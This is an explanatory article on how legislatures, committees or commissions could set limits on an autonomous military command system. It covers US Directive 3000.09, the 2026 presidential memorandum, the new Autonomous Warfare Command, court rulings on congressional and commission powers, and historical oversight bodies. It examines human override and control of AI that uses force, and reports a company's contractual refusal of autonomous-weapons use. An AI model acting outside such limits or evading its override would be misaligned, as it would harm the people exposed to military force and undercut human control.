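# Legislative and committee control of an autonomous military command system

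## What an autonomous command system is and who sets its limits now

An autonomous command system is military AI that selects targets, allocates forces and sequences operations across many weapons, with or without human approval of each act. It takes over work that officers and their staffs do in a headquarters, such as deciding which enemy launcher to hit first, which battery or drone unit should hit it, and what has to happen beforehand. No state is publicly known to have given a machine independent command of this kind, but there have been public steps in that direction, many of them American. These steps raise the question of who should set the limits on such a system's use of force. In the United States, the executive branch now sets nearly all of them. A legislature, one of its committees or an independent commission could take over some or all of that job, and the general term for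 any body that does so is "oversight body".

### Weapons, decision aids and command systems

An autonomous command system directs many weapons at once and decides how they work together. The weapons can be quite simple. Software that decides where ordinary artillery fires controls more of a battle than a sophisticated missile does. Public argument about military AI mostly concerns single weapons. An autonomous weapon, such as a munition that circles over an area until its sensors find a radar to attack, picks its own target, but someone else decides whether, where and why to launch it. A decision aid sorts intelligence, proposes targets or compares plans, and a person decides what to do with the output.

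Whether software is a decision aid or a command system depends partly on how people use its output, so the same software can go from one to the other without being changed. It is an aid when a staff checks each proposed target against its own intelligence, but it is in effect a command system when that staff approves the whole list because it has no time to check. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the "kill chain" (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right and calls for new definitions and regulation to reflect this.

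As far as outsiders can see, the US military still uses AI in command as a decision aid. Maven Smart System, the best-known example, combines sensor data and shows possible targets to human staff. It is one of many AI projects at the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War). A congressional watchdog's review found more than 300 in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

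In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at, but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters saw the text and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress might force the US to adopt completely autonomous systems. It also states that reliance on AI would require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

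A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. On the same day, the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described them as a network of AI agents with human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. Outsiders have few ways to check these claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, notes that senior officials have never publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or already has lethal autonomous weapons. The absence of any publicly known machine commander is therefore fairly weak evidence that none is in preparation.

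### What the human does

Specialists sort these systems by what a person does when the system is about to use force. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each act. With a human "on the loop", the system acts unless a person watching it steps in. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts without approval and nobody can intervene. The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses its own names for these arrangements and treats each one differently.

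| What the human does | Common phrase | Term in the directive | Extra review by senior officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selects each target or specific group of targets | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Watches, and can stop an engagement | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, except for some defences against incoming attacks |
| Neither | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

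These definitions set a loose standard for human approval. The operator may approve a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks or one flight of aircraft, in a single decision. The software may find, track and rank potential targets and time the shot. A command system that drew up an entire battle plan but required an operator's click before each strike would therefore probably still count as semi-autonomous and avoid the extra review.

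### An invented example

A hypothetical case makes some terms easier to explain. Suppose a state builds an autonomous command system to defend one region. The system directs interceptor missiles, armed drones and artillery. It makes 2,000 engagement decisions a day, each of which is a decision to use force against one target. A nine-member body oversees the system.

The system's remit is the set of tasks, places, targets and dates for which it has authority. For example, it might be authorized to defend one region against certain kinds of attacker until the end of the year. Its parameters are the adjustable limits within that remit, such as a cap on the force it may use in one strike or the classes of target it may currently attack. An override is a human power to block, pause, narrow or shut down what the system is doing.

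Two thousand decisions a day is an average of one every 43 seconds. If an operator needs two minutes to check each one, the checking takes about 67 hours a day, which nine people on eight-hour shifts could cover if the decisions came evenly. But they will not, and if 500 of them fell within a ten-minute missile attack, checking them at the same pace would take 100 operators working at once. Human approval of each act is therefore feasible on an average day but not at the peaks, when the stakes are highest. The nine members of the oversight body could not do the checking themselves, so any control they have must come through the remit, the parameters and the override.

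### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter issued the first version of the directive in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current one in the same post in January 2023. Its central standard is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explains that no fixed level is appropriate in every context, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement here means involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, and does not require hands-on control.

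Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing a requirement for a human in the loop that the Pentagon's directive does not contain. A Pentagon official who says that a human is always in the loop is therefore describing a practice, which the Pentagon could drop without breaking the directive.

Applied to the invented system, the standard would require little of anyone at the moment of firing. A commander who switched the system on for thirty days, over a defined area and under a force ceiling, could claim to have exercised human judgement over all 60,000 engagement decisions that followed by setting the remit. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intended, or else to break off or request more input. Trained operators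 must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements amount to a remit and an override, both held by commanders and operators.

The senior review is additional to ordinary weapons testing and has two stages. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system. Before the forces field it, they must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first stage, the officials check the design, the test plans, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they look for evidence that training and interfaces let operators exercise judgement, that engineers can reprogram the system fast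 enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that somebody is monitoring for changes in the data or environment that could cause failures. A working group of government employees and serving personnel, all representing offices inside the Pentagon, advises them. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the whole procedure.

Under these exemptions, the invented system needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and it only intercepts missiles and drones that are attacking bases with people on them. It needs review once it sends artillery against the crews who launched the missiles. If the military later wants it to attack a substantially different set of targets, the officials must start the review again. This last rule is a good one that an oversight body might well copy.

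The directive may not cover command systems. It applies to weapon systems, excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary. A lawyer could argue that software which sends firing orders to crewed batteries is headquarters equipment. The better reply is probably that the software and the weapons together select and engage targets without further input from an operator, which is how the Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system. But that reply works only if no human acts between the order and the shot. If a gun crew carries out the order, even one that never questions orders, it is unclear whether the definition applies. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that updating the existing definitions would be enough. For command systems,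 the update would have to address software whose orders are carried out by human crews.

All of this is executive policy. The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has imposed reporting requirements through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. The secretary of defense must tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A section of the most recent act, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, also requires Congress to be notified of waivers. None of these provisions requires the Pentagon to get the committees' consent.

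### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump used that freedom on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. CSIS points out that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

The memorandum sets the direction of the revision but leaves its content to the Pentagon. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and must fit a general policy of faster adoption. The memorandum defines "chain of command" as a succession of individuals, so, taken literally, a machine cannot hold a place in it. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but does not specify who should have that ability. The accountability clause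 makes commanders and agency heads answerable for free speech, surveillance, privacy and constitutional protections. The memorandum has no corresponding clause on the use of force, apart from a general requirement that AI systems operate within applicable law and policy.

The order drew objections at once. Vincent (2026) reports in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* that a member of Congress wrote to the Pentagon about the planned changes. Unlike CSIS and Tan, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI mandate*, published as the deadline arrived, argued that better definitions cannot solve the harder problem and that designers should build human control into the systems themselves. A legislature would need both clear definitions and built-in controls, because a rule must still establish which software has to have those controls.

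As of 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline, no new version could be found publicly, though one may exist. The Pentagon withheld its April targeting doctrine from the public, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. The defence committees should know whether there is a new version, because the 30-day duty covers any change to the directive. Everyone else still has to work from the 2023 text.

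### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The plan is for a human headquarters, led by a four-star officer, that buys and fields drones and robots for all the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants to give it "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment and careers that the Army or Navy has, and to combine procurement with operations. Such commands are rare; the US has 11 combatant commands and last added one, Space Command, in 2019, according to *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* in The Straits Times. If the US built an autonomous command system, the new command would be an obvious place for it, although nothing in the published plans provides for one.

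An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set out the timetable in a memo of 30 November. Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team is to confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers by 31 December 2026. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

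Sources disagree about how much of this needs Congress. Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command requires authorisation by statute. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig write in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the president can create the command under existing law and must then notify Congress within 60 days, though the budget and buying powers that Hegseth has in mind may need legislation. West and Strasiser seem closer to the lawyers' view, since their memo provides that the secretary can delegate whatever authorities he already has if no legislation is forthcoming.

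Congress will still have leverage over the project, and the timing gives the opposition more of it. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. The deadline for choosing a commander, who needs the Senate's approval, is four days later. Senators could use the hearing to ask the nominee to commit to what the command will and will not automate. Such commitments are politically useful but have little legal force, since a commander's promise to a committee does not bind the president.

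### Whether a company can set the limits

Private companies build many of the models that military AI runs on, and they can try to set their own limits through their contracts. In February 2026 a dispute over such limits broke out between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not let a supplier restrict uses that the Pentagon considered lawful. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and in October was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington for a rehearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

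There are reasonable arguments for and against letting a developer set limits by contract. A developer usually knows better than its customers where a model fails, and a contract can impose a limit years before a legislature does. But the developer is unelected, its terms can change with its management or finances, and a supplier able to withdraw a system during a war would have something close to the power to override the armed forces.

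Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gives the executive control over the limits on military AI, as far as a memorandum can. Agencies must ensure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which US forces depend. They must also end contracts, so far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this as an order to drop any AI company that wishes to limit government use of its products. That reading goes slightly beyond the text, which refers to repeated conduct, but it fairly describes how a supplier would understand the requirement. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. They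 must report these to two of the president's assistants, but the memorandum does not provide for any report to Congress.

A company's refusal is therefore a poor substitute for public limits, because the government can change supplier. However, the prohibition covers companies and adversaries and does not change a legislature's powers. The White House directed agencies to carry out the memorandum consistently with applicable law, so a constitutional statute that gave Congress or a commission an override would prevail over it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Congress had begun to draft its own rules, with the Senate Armed Services Committee approving provisions on autonomous weapons on 10 June, five days after the president signed the memorandum.

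## Choosing the oversight body and its legal powers

A state can realistically choose among five kinds of body outside the executive to limit an autonomous command system. The whole legislature can act by passing a statute. A standing committee, which is a permanent committee of one chamber, such as the Senate Armed Services Committee, can act on that chamber's behalf. A joint committee has members from both chambers. An independent commission consists of appointed experts, and an advisory ethics board gives nonbinding opinions. The table compares them under American law, which restricts committees and commissions more than the law of most democracies does.

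| Body | What it could bind | How fast it acts | Expertise | Answers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole legislature | The president, the Pentagon and the system's remit, by statute | Usually months, occasionally days | Thin, and scattered across committees | Voters |
| Standing committee | Nobody outside its own chamber, though it can summon witnesses and draft laws | Days | Good on defence, patchy on software | Its chamber |
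| Joint committee | Nobody outside the two chambers | Days | Potentially the best in the legislature, if it has technical staff | Both chambers |
| Independent commission | The Pentagon, so far as a statute allows, but the president can dismiss its members | Hours to weeks, depending on staff | Potentially the best of the five | The president |
| Advisory ethics board | Nobody | Months for each opinion | Strong on law and ethics, weaker on operations | Whoever appoints it |

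Congress can legislate quickly when it agrees. It authorised force against those behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 within three days. The operative text was about sixty words long and set no geographical limit or end date, and presidents relied on it for two decades against groups that in some cases did not exist in 2001. A remit written that quickly would probably be just as loose.

The lack of technical expertise is easier to fix, because Congress could hire experts. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members their own technical advice. They now depend on the Government Accountability Office, the Congressional Research Service and the Pentagon, which they are supposed to oversee. A joint committee with permanent technical staff would be better placed to monitor the command system than the present armed services and appropriations committees, which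 each see only part of it.

### What Congress may regulate

The US Constitution divides military power between Congress and the president. Article I lets Congress declare war, raise armies and make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Congress has used its power to make these rules to write the military's criminal code and, in 2005, to forbid cruel treatment of prisoners. A statute barring an autonomous command system from attacking crewed vehicles inside cities would resemble those laws. Congress can also argue, more simply, that it does not have to provide the system at all.

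Article II makes the president commander in chief. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, in a separate opinion of 1866, argued that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". On that view, Congress could forbid a class of target but could not order a battery to spare a particular bridge on a particular night. Many useful limits fall between these two examples. A force ceiling for one region is a general rule in form, but if the country is fighting only in that region, it also shapes the campaign. It is hard to predict how a court would treat such a ceiling.

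Lawyers usually approach such conflicts through *Youngstown*, a case from 1952. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the justices ruled that he had no authority to do so. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which later courts adopted as their guide, sorts a president's acts into three categories according to what Congress has done:

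1. Congress has authorised the act. The president then has all of his own power plus whatever Congress can delegate, and a challenger will almost always lose.
2. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends on circumstances more than on legal theory.
3. Congress has forbidden it, expressly or by implication. The president can then rely only on powers that Congress cannot touch.

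Autonomous command is now mostly in the second category. Congress has demanded reports about autonomous weapons, but has not said which decisions a machine may make. If Congress authorised the hypothetical regional defence system for a stated remit, operations within that remit would move to the first category. If it also prohibited operations outside the remit, those would move to the third. Jackson thought that Congress's rules for the forces could "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions". No court appears to have decided how far such rules can limit a machine's choice of targets.

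The Supreme Court's 1804 decision in Little v. Barreme favours Congress. During an undeclared naval war with France in the 1790s, Congress authorised the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. The administration told its captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well. Captain George Little followed the instructions, and the Court held him personally liable for seizing a ship leaving a French port. Immunity rules would probably spare an officer from paying today, but a statute still overrides a conflicting order.

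Presidents sometimes win in the third category. In 2015 the Supreme Court let the executive disregard a statute about passports because it considered the recognition of foreign states to be the president's power alone. A president's lawyers would make the same argument about tactical command. Congress's position is therefore stronger when it writes general rules before a conflict than when it tries to change an operation already under way.

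### Why a Senate committee cannot hold the switch

Congress could not validly give the Senate Armed Services Committee the power to pause the regional defence system by majority vote, even in a law signed by the president. This would be a legislative veto, a power that lets one chamber or committee cancel an executive act without passing a law. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) rules it out.

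A committee vote to pause the defence system would be invalid because it would change what a commander may lawfully do. Congress can change the rights and duties of people outside Congress only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president, who may veto it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in the case of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge, acting under powers that Congress had given the attorney general, suspended his deportation. The statute allowed either chamber to reverse such a decision, and the House did so in December 1975. The Court held that the House had exercised legislative power, because its vote required Chadha to leave and the attorney general to deport him.

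A defender of the committee's switch might argue that the veto is a condition of the original authorisation, since Congress let the Pentagon use the system only for as long as the committee does not object. Justice Byron White made much the same argument for the immigration statute in his dissent. The majority answered that Congress must abide by a delegation of power until it passes another law to change it. Giving the committee a technical key, such as a code the software needs to run, would not help either, because the legal effect on the commander would be the same.

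The history of the immigration statute also suggests that a committee would use such a switch badly. Congress originally handled hard cases through special bills. In 1937 the House spent more than five hours on four of these and finished none. Under a 1948 law, both chambers had to approve each suspension, and a year later a House committee reported that handling many thousands of cases annually was "not workable". Members paid little attention even to the veto procedure, which required Congress to act only when it objected. The House voted on Chadha's case without a debate, a recorded vote or a printed copy of the resolution. The hypothetical command system would make more engagement decisions in about a week than the yearly caseload that Congress had found unmanageable.

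The Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* prevents Congress from instead giving the switch to an official of its own. A deficit-reduction law had required the comptroller general, the head of Congress's audit office, to calculate spending cuts that the president then had to order. Congress could remove the comptroller general for reasons as broad as inefficiency. The justices reasoned that an official obeys whoever can remove him, so Congress would in effect be carrying out the law itself. They considered it irrelevant that Congress and the comptroller general were on good terms or that removal was unlikely.

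The Supreme Court found that the comptroller general had to interpret the statute and exercise judgement about facts, and it rejected his defenders' argument that the job was mechanical. The same reasoning applies to a design in which a Senate employee must stop the system whenever its error rate passes a number fixed in law. Someone would have to decide what counts as an error, which incidents to include and whether the data were good enough. Congress can therefore set the number by statute but must leave an executive official to apply it.

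The remaining possibility is to put the legislators on a separate board. Congress tried this when it leased Washington's two airports to a regional authority in the 1980s. It created a review board of nine members of Congress, with a veto over the authority's major decisions, and wrote in the law that they served in their individual capacities, on behalf of airport users. In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Supreme Court disregarded that description and treated the board as an agent of Congress. It held that if the board's power was executive, agents of Congress could not hold it, and if it was legislative, the board could not exercise it without a vote of both chambers and presentation to the president. Congress then rewrote the law, and a federal appeals court struck down the revised board as well. After these rulings,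 a nine-member override board of senators would have little chance of surviving a court challenge.

These rulings have not stopped committees from exercising informal vetoes. Congress kept writing committee-approval clauses into laws after 1983. Presidents objected to the clauses when signing, but agencies often complied anyway because the same committees help decide their budgets. The executive can still abandon an informal arrangement when it cares enough about the outcome. In 2019 the Pentagon moved $1 billion to fund barriers on the Mexican border over the objections of committees whose approval it had customarily sought. An informal understanding about a command system might survive routine changes to the system's parameters, but it is a poor safeguard in a serious wartime disagreement.

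### What Congress can lawfully do

Congress can still pass a statute that requires the system to have an override, specifies what the override must be able to do, lists conditions under which the system must stop, and names the executive post whose holder must operate the override. It cannot keep control of the person in that post. The statute would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so the incoming Democratic majorities will need either President Trump's agreement or many Republican votes.

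A "report-and-wait" rule is the nearest lawful substitute for a committee veto. The executive must report a proposed decision and then wait a fixed period before acting on it, during which Congress can pass a law to stop it. In *Chadha* the Supreme Court cited with approval the federal rules of court procedure, which could not take effect until Congress had had a session to examine them. In 1973 Congress used a similar waiting period to delay proposed rules of evidence, which it later rewrote. Under such a rule, the Pentagon might have to wait thirty days before adding a new class of target to the invented system.

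Report-and-wait is weak because the president can veto a resolution that blocks his decision. American arms exports already work this way. In 2019 the administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Both chambers voted to block some of the sales, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him, so Congress could not stop the sales. An emergency exception for a command system would be hard to refuse, because an enemy would not hold off for a thirty-day waiting period. The drafters would therefore need to make the exception expire quickly.

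Each chamber controls its own procedure, so it could make the waiting period more useful by adopting a rule that an objection from its armed services committee triggers a floor vote within five days. The rule would bind only that chamber, so it would avoid the problem in *Chadha*. It would also stop party leaders from keeping the question off the floor and give committee members more reason to read the reports.

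Senate confirmation is one of the few powers that the Constitution gives to a single chamber without a presidential veto. The officials who conduct the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons already hold posts that require Senate confirmation. Congress could make one of them, or the holder of a new post, legally responsible for the override, and the Senate could then reject nominees who would not explain when they would use it. The Senate has the most influence before the vote, because it can remove a confirmed official only by convicting them after the House has impeached them. The Supreme Court also listed reporting requirements and time limits on authorisations among Congress's lawful tools. Time limits may be the most useful, because those who want the system to continue would have to pass a new law.

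These limits are specific to the United States. The British Parliament could give a select committee a binding veto by ordinary statute, since British courts do not strike down its Acts. In such a country the main obstacle is political, because a government with a majority has little reason to create a body that can overrule it.

### An independent commission

*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) makes it harder to keep the override away from both the president and congressional politics by giving it to a commission. Congress had long created commissions whose members served fixed terms and whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect, but the Supreme Court's ruling ended that arrangement for most commissions with real power. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the five-member Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling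 them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the justices held, by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must act through subordinates and can answer for them only if he can dismiss them at will. The FTC made binding rules, decided cases against companies and sued on behalf of the United States, all of which Roberts classed as executive. The majority therefore overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the commission's members. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that the founders held more varied views than the majority acknowledged.

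The majority did not fully define executive power, but a commission that could order the armed forces to stop using a system would be exercising it under almost any definition. The president could dismiss its members as soon as they voted. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) reports that Sotomayor lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, among the agencies now in doubt. The NRC is perhaps the closest existing model for an expert body that regulates a dangerous technology.

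The Federal Reserve may be an exception, but the sources disagree about how settled this is. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the justices upheld removal protections for the Fed's governors on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the central bank's distinct history. The National Law Review describes the constitutional question as still open. Even if the exception holds, it would not protect a military AI commission, which has no early American predecessor comparable to the first national banks.

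A commission can keep its independence if it gives up command of the system. The Supreme Court left Congress free to set up independent agencies that assist it with its own work, and pointed to an earlier ruling that treats investigating and informing as aids to legislation. Such a commission could examine the system, question engineers and advise Congress on the next statute. Congress would probably have to guarantee the commission's access to classified systems by law, since the Pentagon would have strong reasons to delay it.

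The alternative is to accept the president's power to dismiss members but adopt procedural rules that make dismissal less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which prevent a commission from acting with too few members, and supermajority voting rules, which can require support from at least one minority-party member. It warns that both could slow an agency or stop it from acting at all.

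For a command system, the most important question is what happens when the commission cannot act. Suppose it has nine members and needs six votes to act, and the president dismisses four. If the system may run only while the commission keeps renewing its approval, the remaining five cannot renew it, and the system must stop when the current approval expires. If the system may run until the commission votes to stop it, the remaining five cannot stop it. The first design is safer for a legislature that distrusts the president. It is also easier to challenge in court, because a lapse during a war would look like interference with command. The Congressional Research Service points out that the justices have never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, but this may not carry over to the battlefield.

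Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his separate opinion that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take power back from agencies that the president now controls. Congress would face the same problem with an autonomous military command system, and could attach limits far more easily when first authorising the system than after the president has it and likes it.

### Earlier bodies and how they fared

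During the War of the Spanish Succession, the Dutch parliament, the States General, gave something close to a battlefield override to civilian deputies who travelled with the army. The Duke of Marlborough commanded the allied forces from 1702, but he could not commit Dutch troops to a battle without the deputies' agreement. In August 1705 he manoeuvred the French into what he thought was a losing position on the river Yssche, near Brussels. The deputies consulted the Dutch generals, who thought the French position too strong, and then refused to let him attack. Marlborough complained bitterly, the Dutch sent more cooperative deputies for the next campaign, and in May 1706 he won one of his greatest victories at Ramillies.

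Dutch historians are kinder to the deputies than English writers, who have tended to treat them as timid amateurs. There is some reason for the Dutch view. One lost battle could have opened the Republic to invasion, professional soldiers often shared the deputies' doubts, and when the deputies did agree to fight at Malplaquet in 1709, the Dutch infantry suffered terrible losses. The deputies used their veto as the Republic wanted, to stop an ally's general from gambling with its army. The veto worked because they lived in the camp and had only a few big decisions to make each season. The equivalent for an autonomous command system would be a veto over starting a new campaign or entering a new region, since no deputy could follow every engagement.

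After early defeats in the Civil War, the US Congress created the Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War in December 1861, with three senators and four representatives. The committee could investigate by summoning witnesses and documents, but it could not give orders. Its members, mostly impatient with cautious generals, pressed Lincoln to dismiss George McClellan and promoted commanders whose politics they liked. Testimony it gathered in secret helped put General Charles Stone in prison for about six months, though he was never charged. The committee also did valuable work, including inquiries into the massacres of Black soldiers at Fort Pillow and of Cheyenne and Arapaho people at Sand Creek.

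Harry Truman learned from that record. When he led a Senate investigation of military contracts in the Second World War, he avoided strategy and concentrated on waste and faulty equipment. An oversight committee for a command system could reasonably do the same by examining error rates, broken rules and poor design, without judging which general has the better plan. Design and strategy would sometimes be hard to separate, because an autonomous command system's plan is a product of its design.

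The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946–1977) is the best American precedent. It had nine members from each chamber, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, had to keep it "fully and currently informed" by law. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to the floor of both chambers. A 1954 law required agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries to be submitted to the committee for thirty days before they could take effect. Its members often served for many years and learned the subject well enough to argue with the experts.

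The committee also improved control over the weapons themselves. In late 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very little to prevent unauthorised use, in some cases only a single American sentry. They urged the new Kennedy administration to adopt electronic locks, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered them for the weapons deployed with NATO forces. The committee could not have ordered the locks itself, but it succeeded because it had access, technical help and members willing to inspect the bases.

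The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy promoted nuclear power and weapons as well as overseeing them, and critics came to think it was protecting the industry from scrutiny. By the mid-1970s it had lost much of its support, and Congress abolished it and divided its work among other committees. A joint committee on military AI would run a similar risk, especially if its members represented districts that build the systems. Fixed terms for members and a separate body to do the testing would reduce that risk, though the committee would lose some experience.

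Germany gives the whole Bundestag, its elected chamber, power over military deployments. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that armed deployments generally need the Bundestag's prior consent, and the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 sets out the procedure. In its request, the government must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. In an emergency the government may deploy forces first and seek consent afterwards. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent, which obliges the government to bring the forces home.

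Those contents come close to the remit of an autonomous command system, and a legislature could adapt them by replacing the number of soldiers with target classes and force ceilings. The Bundestag appears never to have rejected a government request. In 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the vote on sending troops after the September attacks to a vote of confidence in his government, and won narrowly. But refusals may be the wrong measure of the Bundestag's control, because ministers know they need a majority and write their requests accordingly. Mandates for Afghanistan kept most German troops to Kabul and the north for years.

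Two features of the German law would cause problems in other countries. A chancellor depends on a parliamentary majority, so a parliament that refuses a deployment is in effect threatening to replace the government, whereas an American president stays in office and can keep fighting Congress. The Act also defines a deployment by the involvement of soldiers in armed operations. If a system sent only uncrewed weapons abroad, soldiers would still be supervising it somewhere, but a government could dispute whether that counted as involvement. A legislature that borrows the model should make the need for approval depend on the use of force, regardless of where the humans are.

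In 2020 France's defence minister set up an advisory body, the Defence Ethics Committee, whose eighteen civilian and military members consider questions raised by new technology. Its 2021 opinion on autonomy in weapons opposed lethal systems that operate wholly outside human command, but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under conditions that keep humans responsible. The committee cannot bind the minister, and its influence is hard to judge because the minister had rejected fully autonomous killing before it met. Unlike the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine, however, the opinion is public and sets out its reasoning, so officers and legislators can debate it.

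### The case for executive control alone

Some of these precedents support the opposing argument. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court drew on a similar history. After independence, most American states had weak governors who could act only with the consent of a council, and the framers of the Constitution deliberately rejected that model for the presidency. The Court quoted Alexander Hamilton's argument that putting several people in charge of the executive reduces "activity, secrecy, and dispatch" and makes it harder to know whom to blame for a failure.

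Each point has some merit for a command system. If a committee and a general can both change its parameters, the forces under it may receive contradictory orders. If a statute publishes the list of targets that the system will not attack, the enemy will place its launchers beside them. No committee can meet during a ten-minute missile attack. An advocate of executive control could add that voters can punish a president for a disastrous war, while each of nine commissioners or twenty-odd senators can claim to have been outvoted.

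The need for speed is a good reason to leave the emergency override with officers on duty, but it does not justify letting the executive write the remit alone. Neither a legislature nor the president could review each engagement during a missile attack, so either would depend on limits written beforehand. Those limits take weeks or months to write, whoever writes them.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, but it has familiar remedies. The atomic energy committee handled some of the most sensitive secrets of the Cold War, and the intelligence committees already learn of covert operations. Congress could put the general rules in a public statute and the exact parameters in a classified annex. Leaks could still happen. A large committee is more likely to leak than a small one, which is another reason to prefer a single joint committee to four separate ones.

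A statute that sets a remit does not violate unity of command, because it does not create a second commander. Officers already work under the law of armed conflict and rules of engagement, and these are not thought to break the chain of command. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons also divides authority, so the department evidently does not believe that one person must make this kind of decision.

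Hamilton's point about blame is the strongest, but an autonomous command system weakens it. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court relied on James Madison's description of a chain in which officers of every rank depend on the president, who depends on the community. The president controls these officers partly because he can dismiss them, but the threat of dismissal has no effect on a machine. When the machine makes a bad decision, the commander can blame the software, the programmers can blame the data, and the president can blame them all. Making one official responsible by statute for the remit and the override would restore some of the accountability Hamilton wanted.

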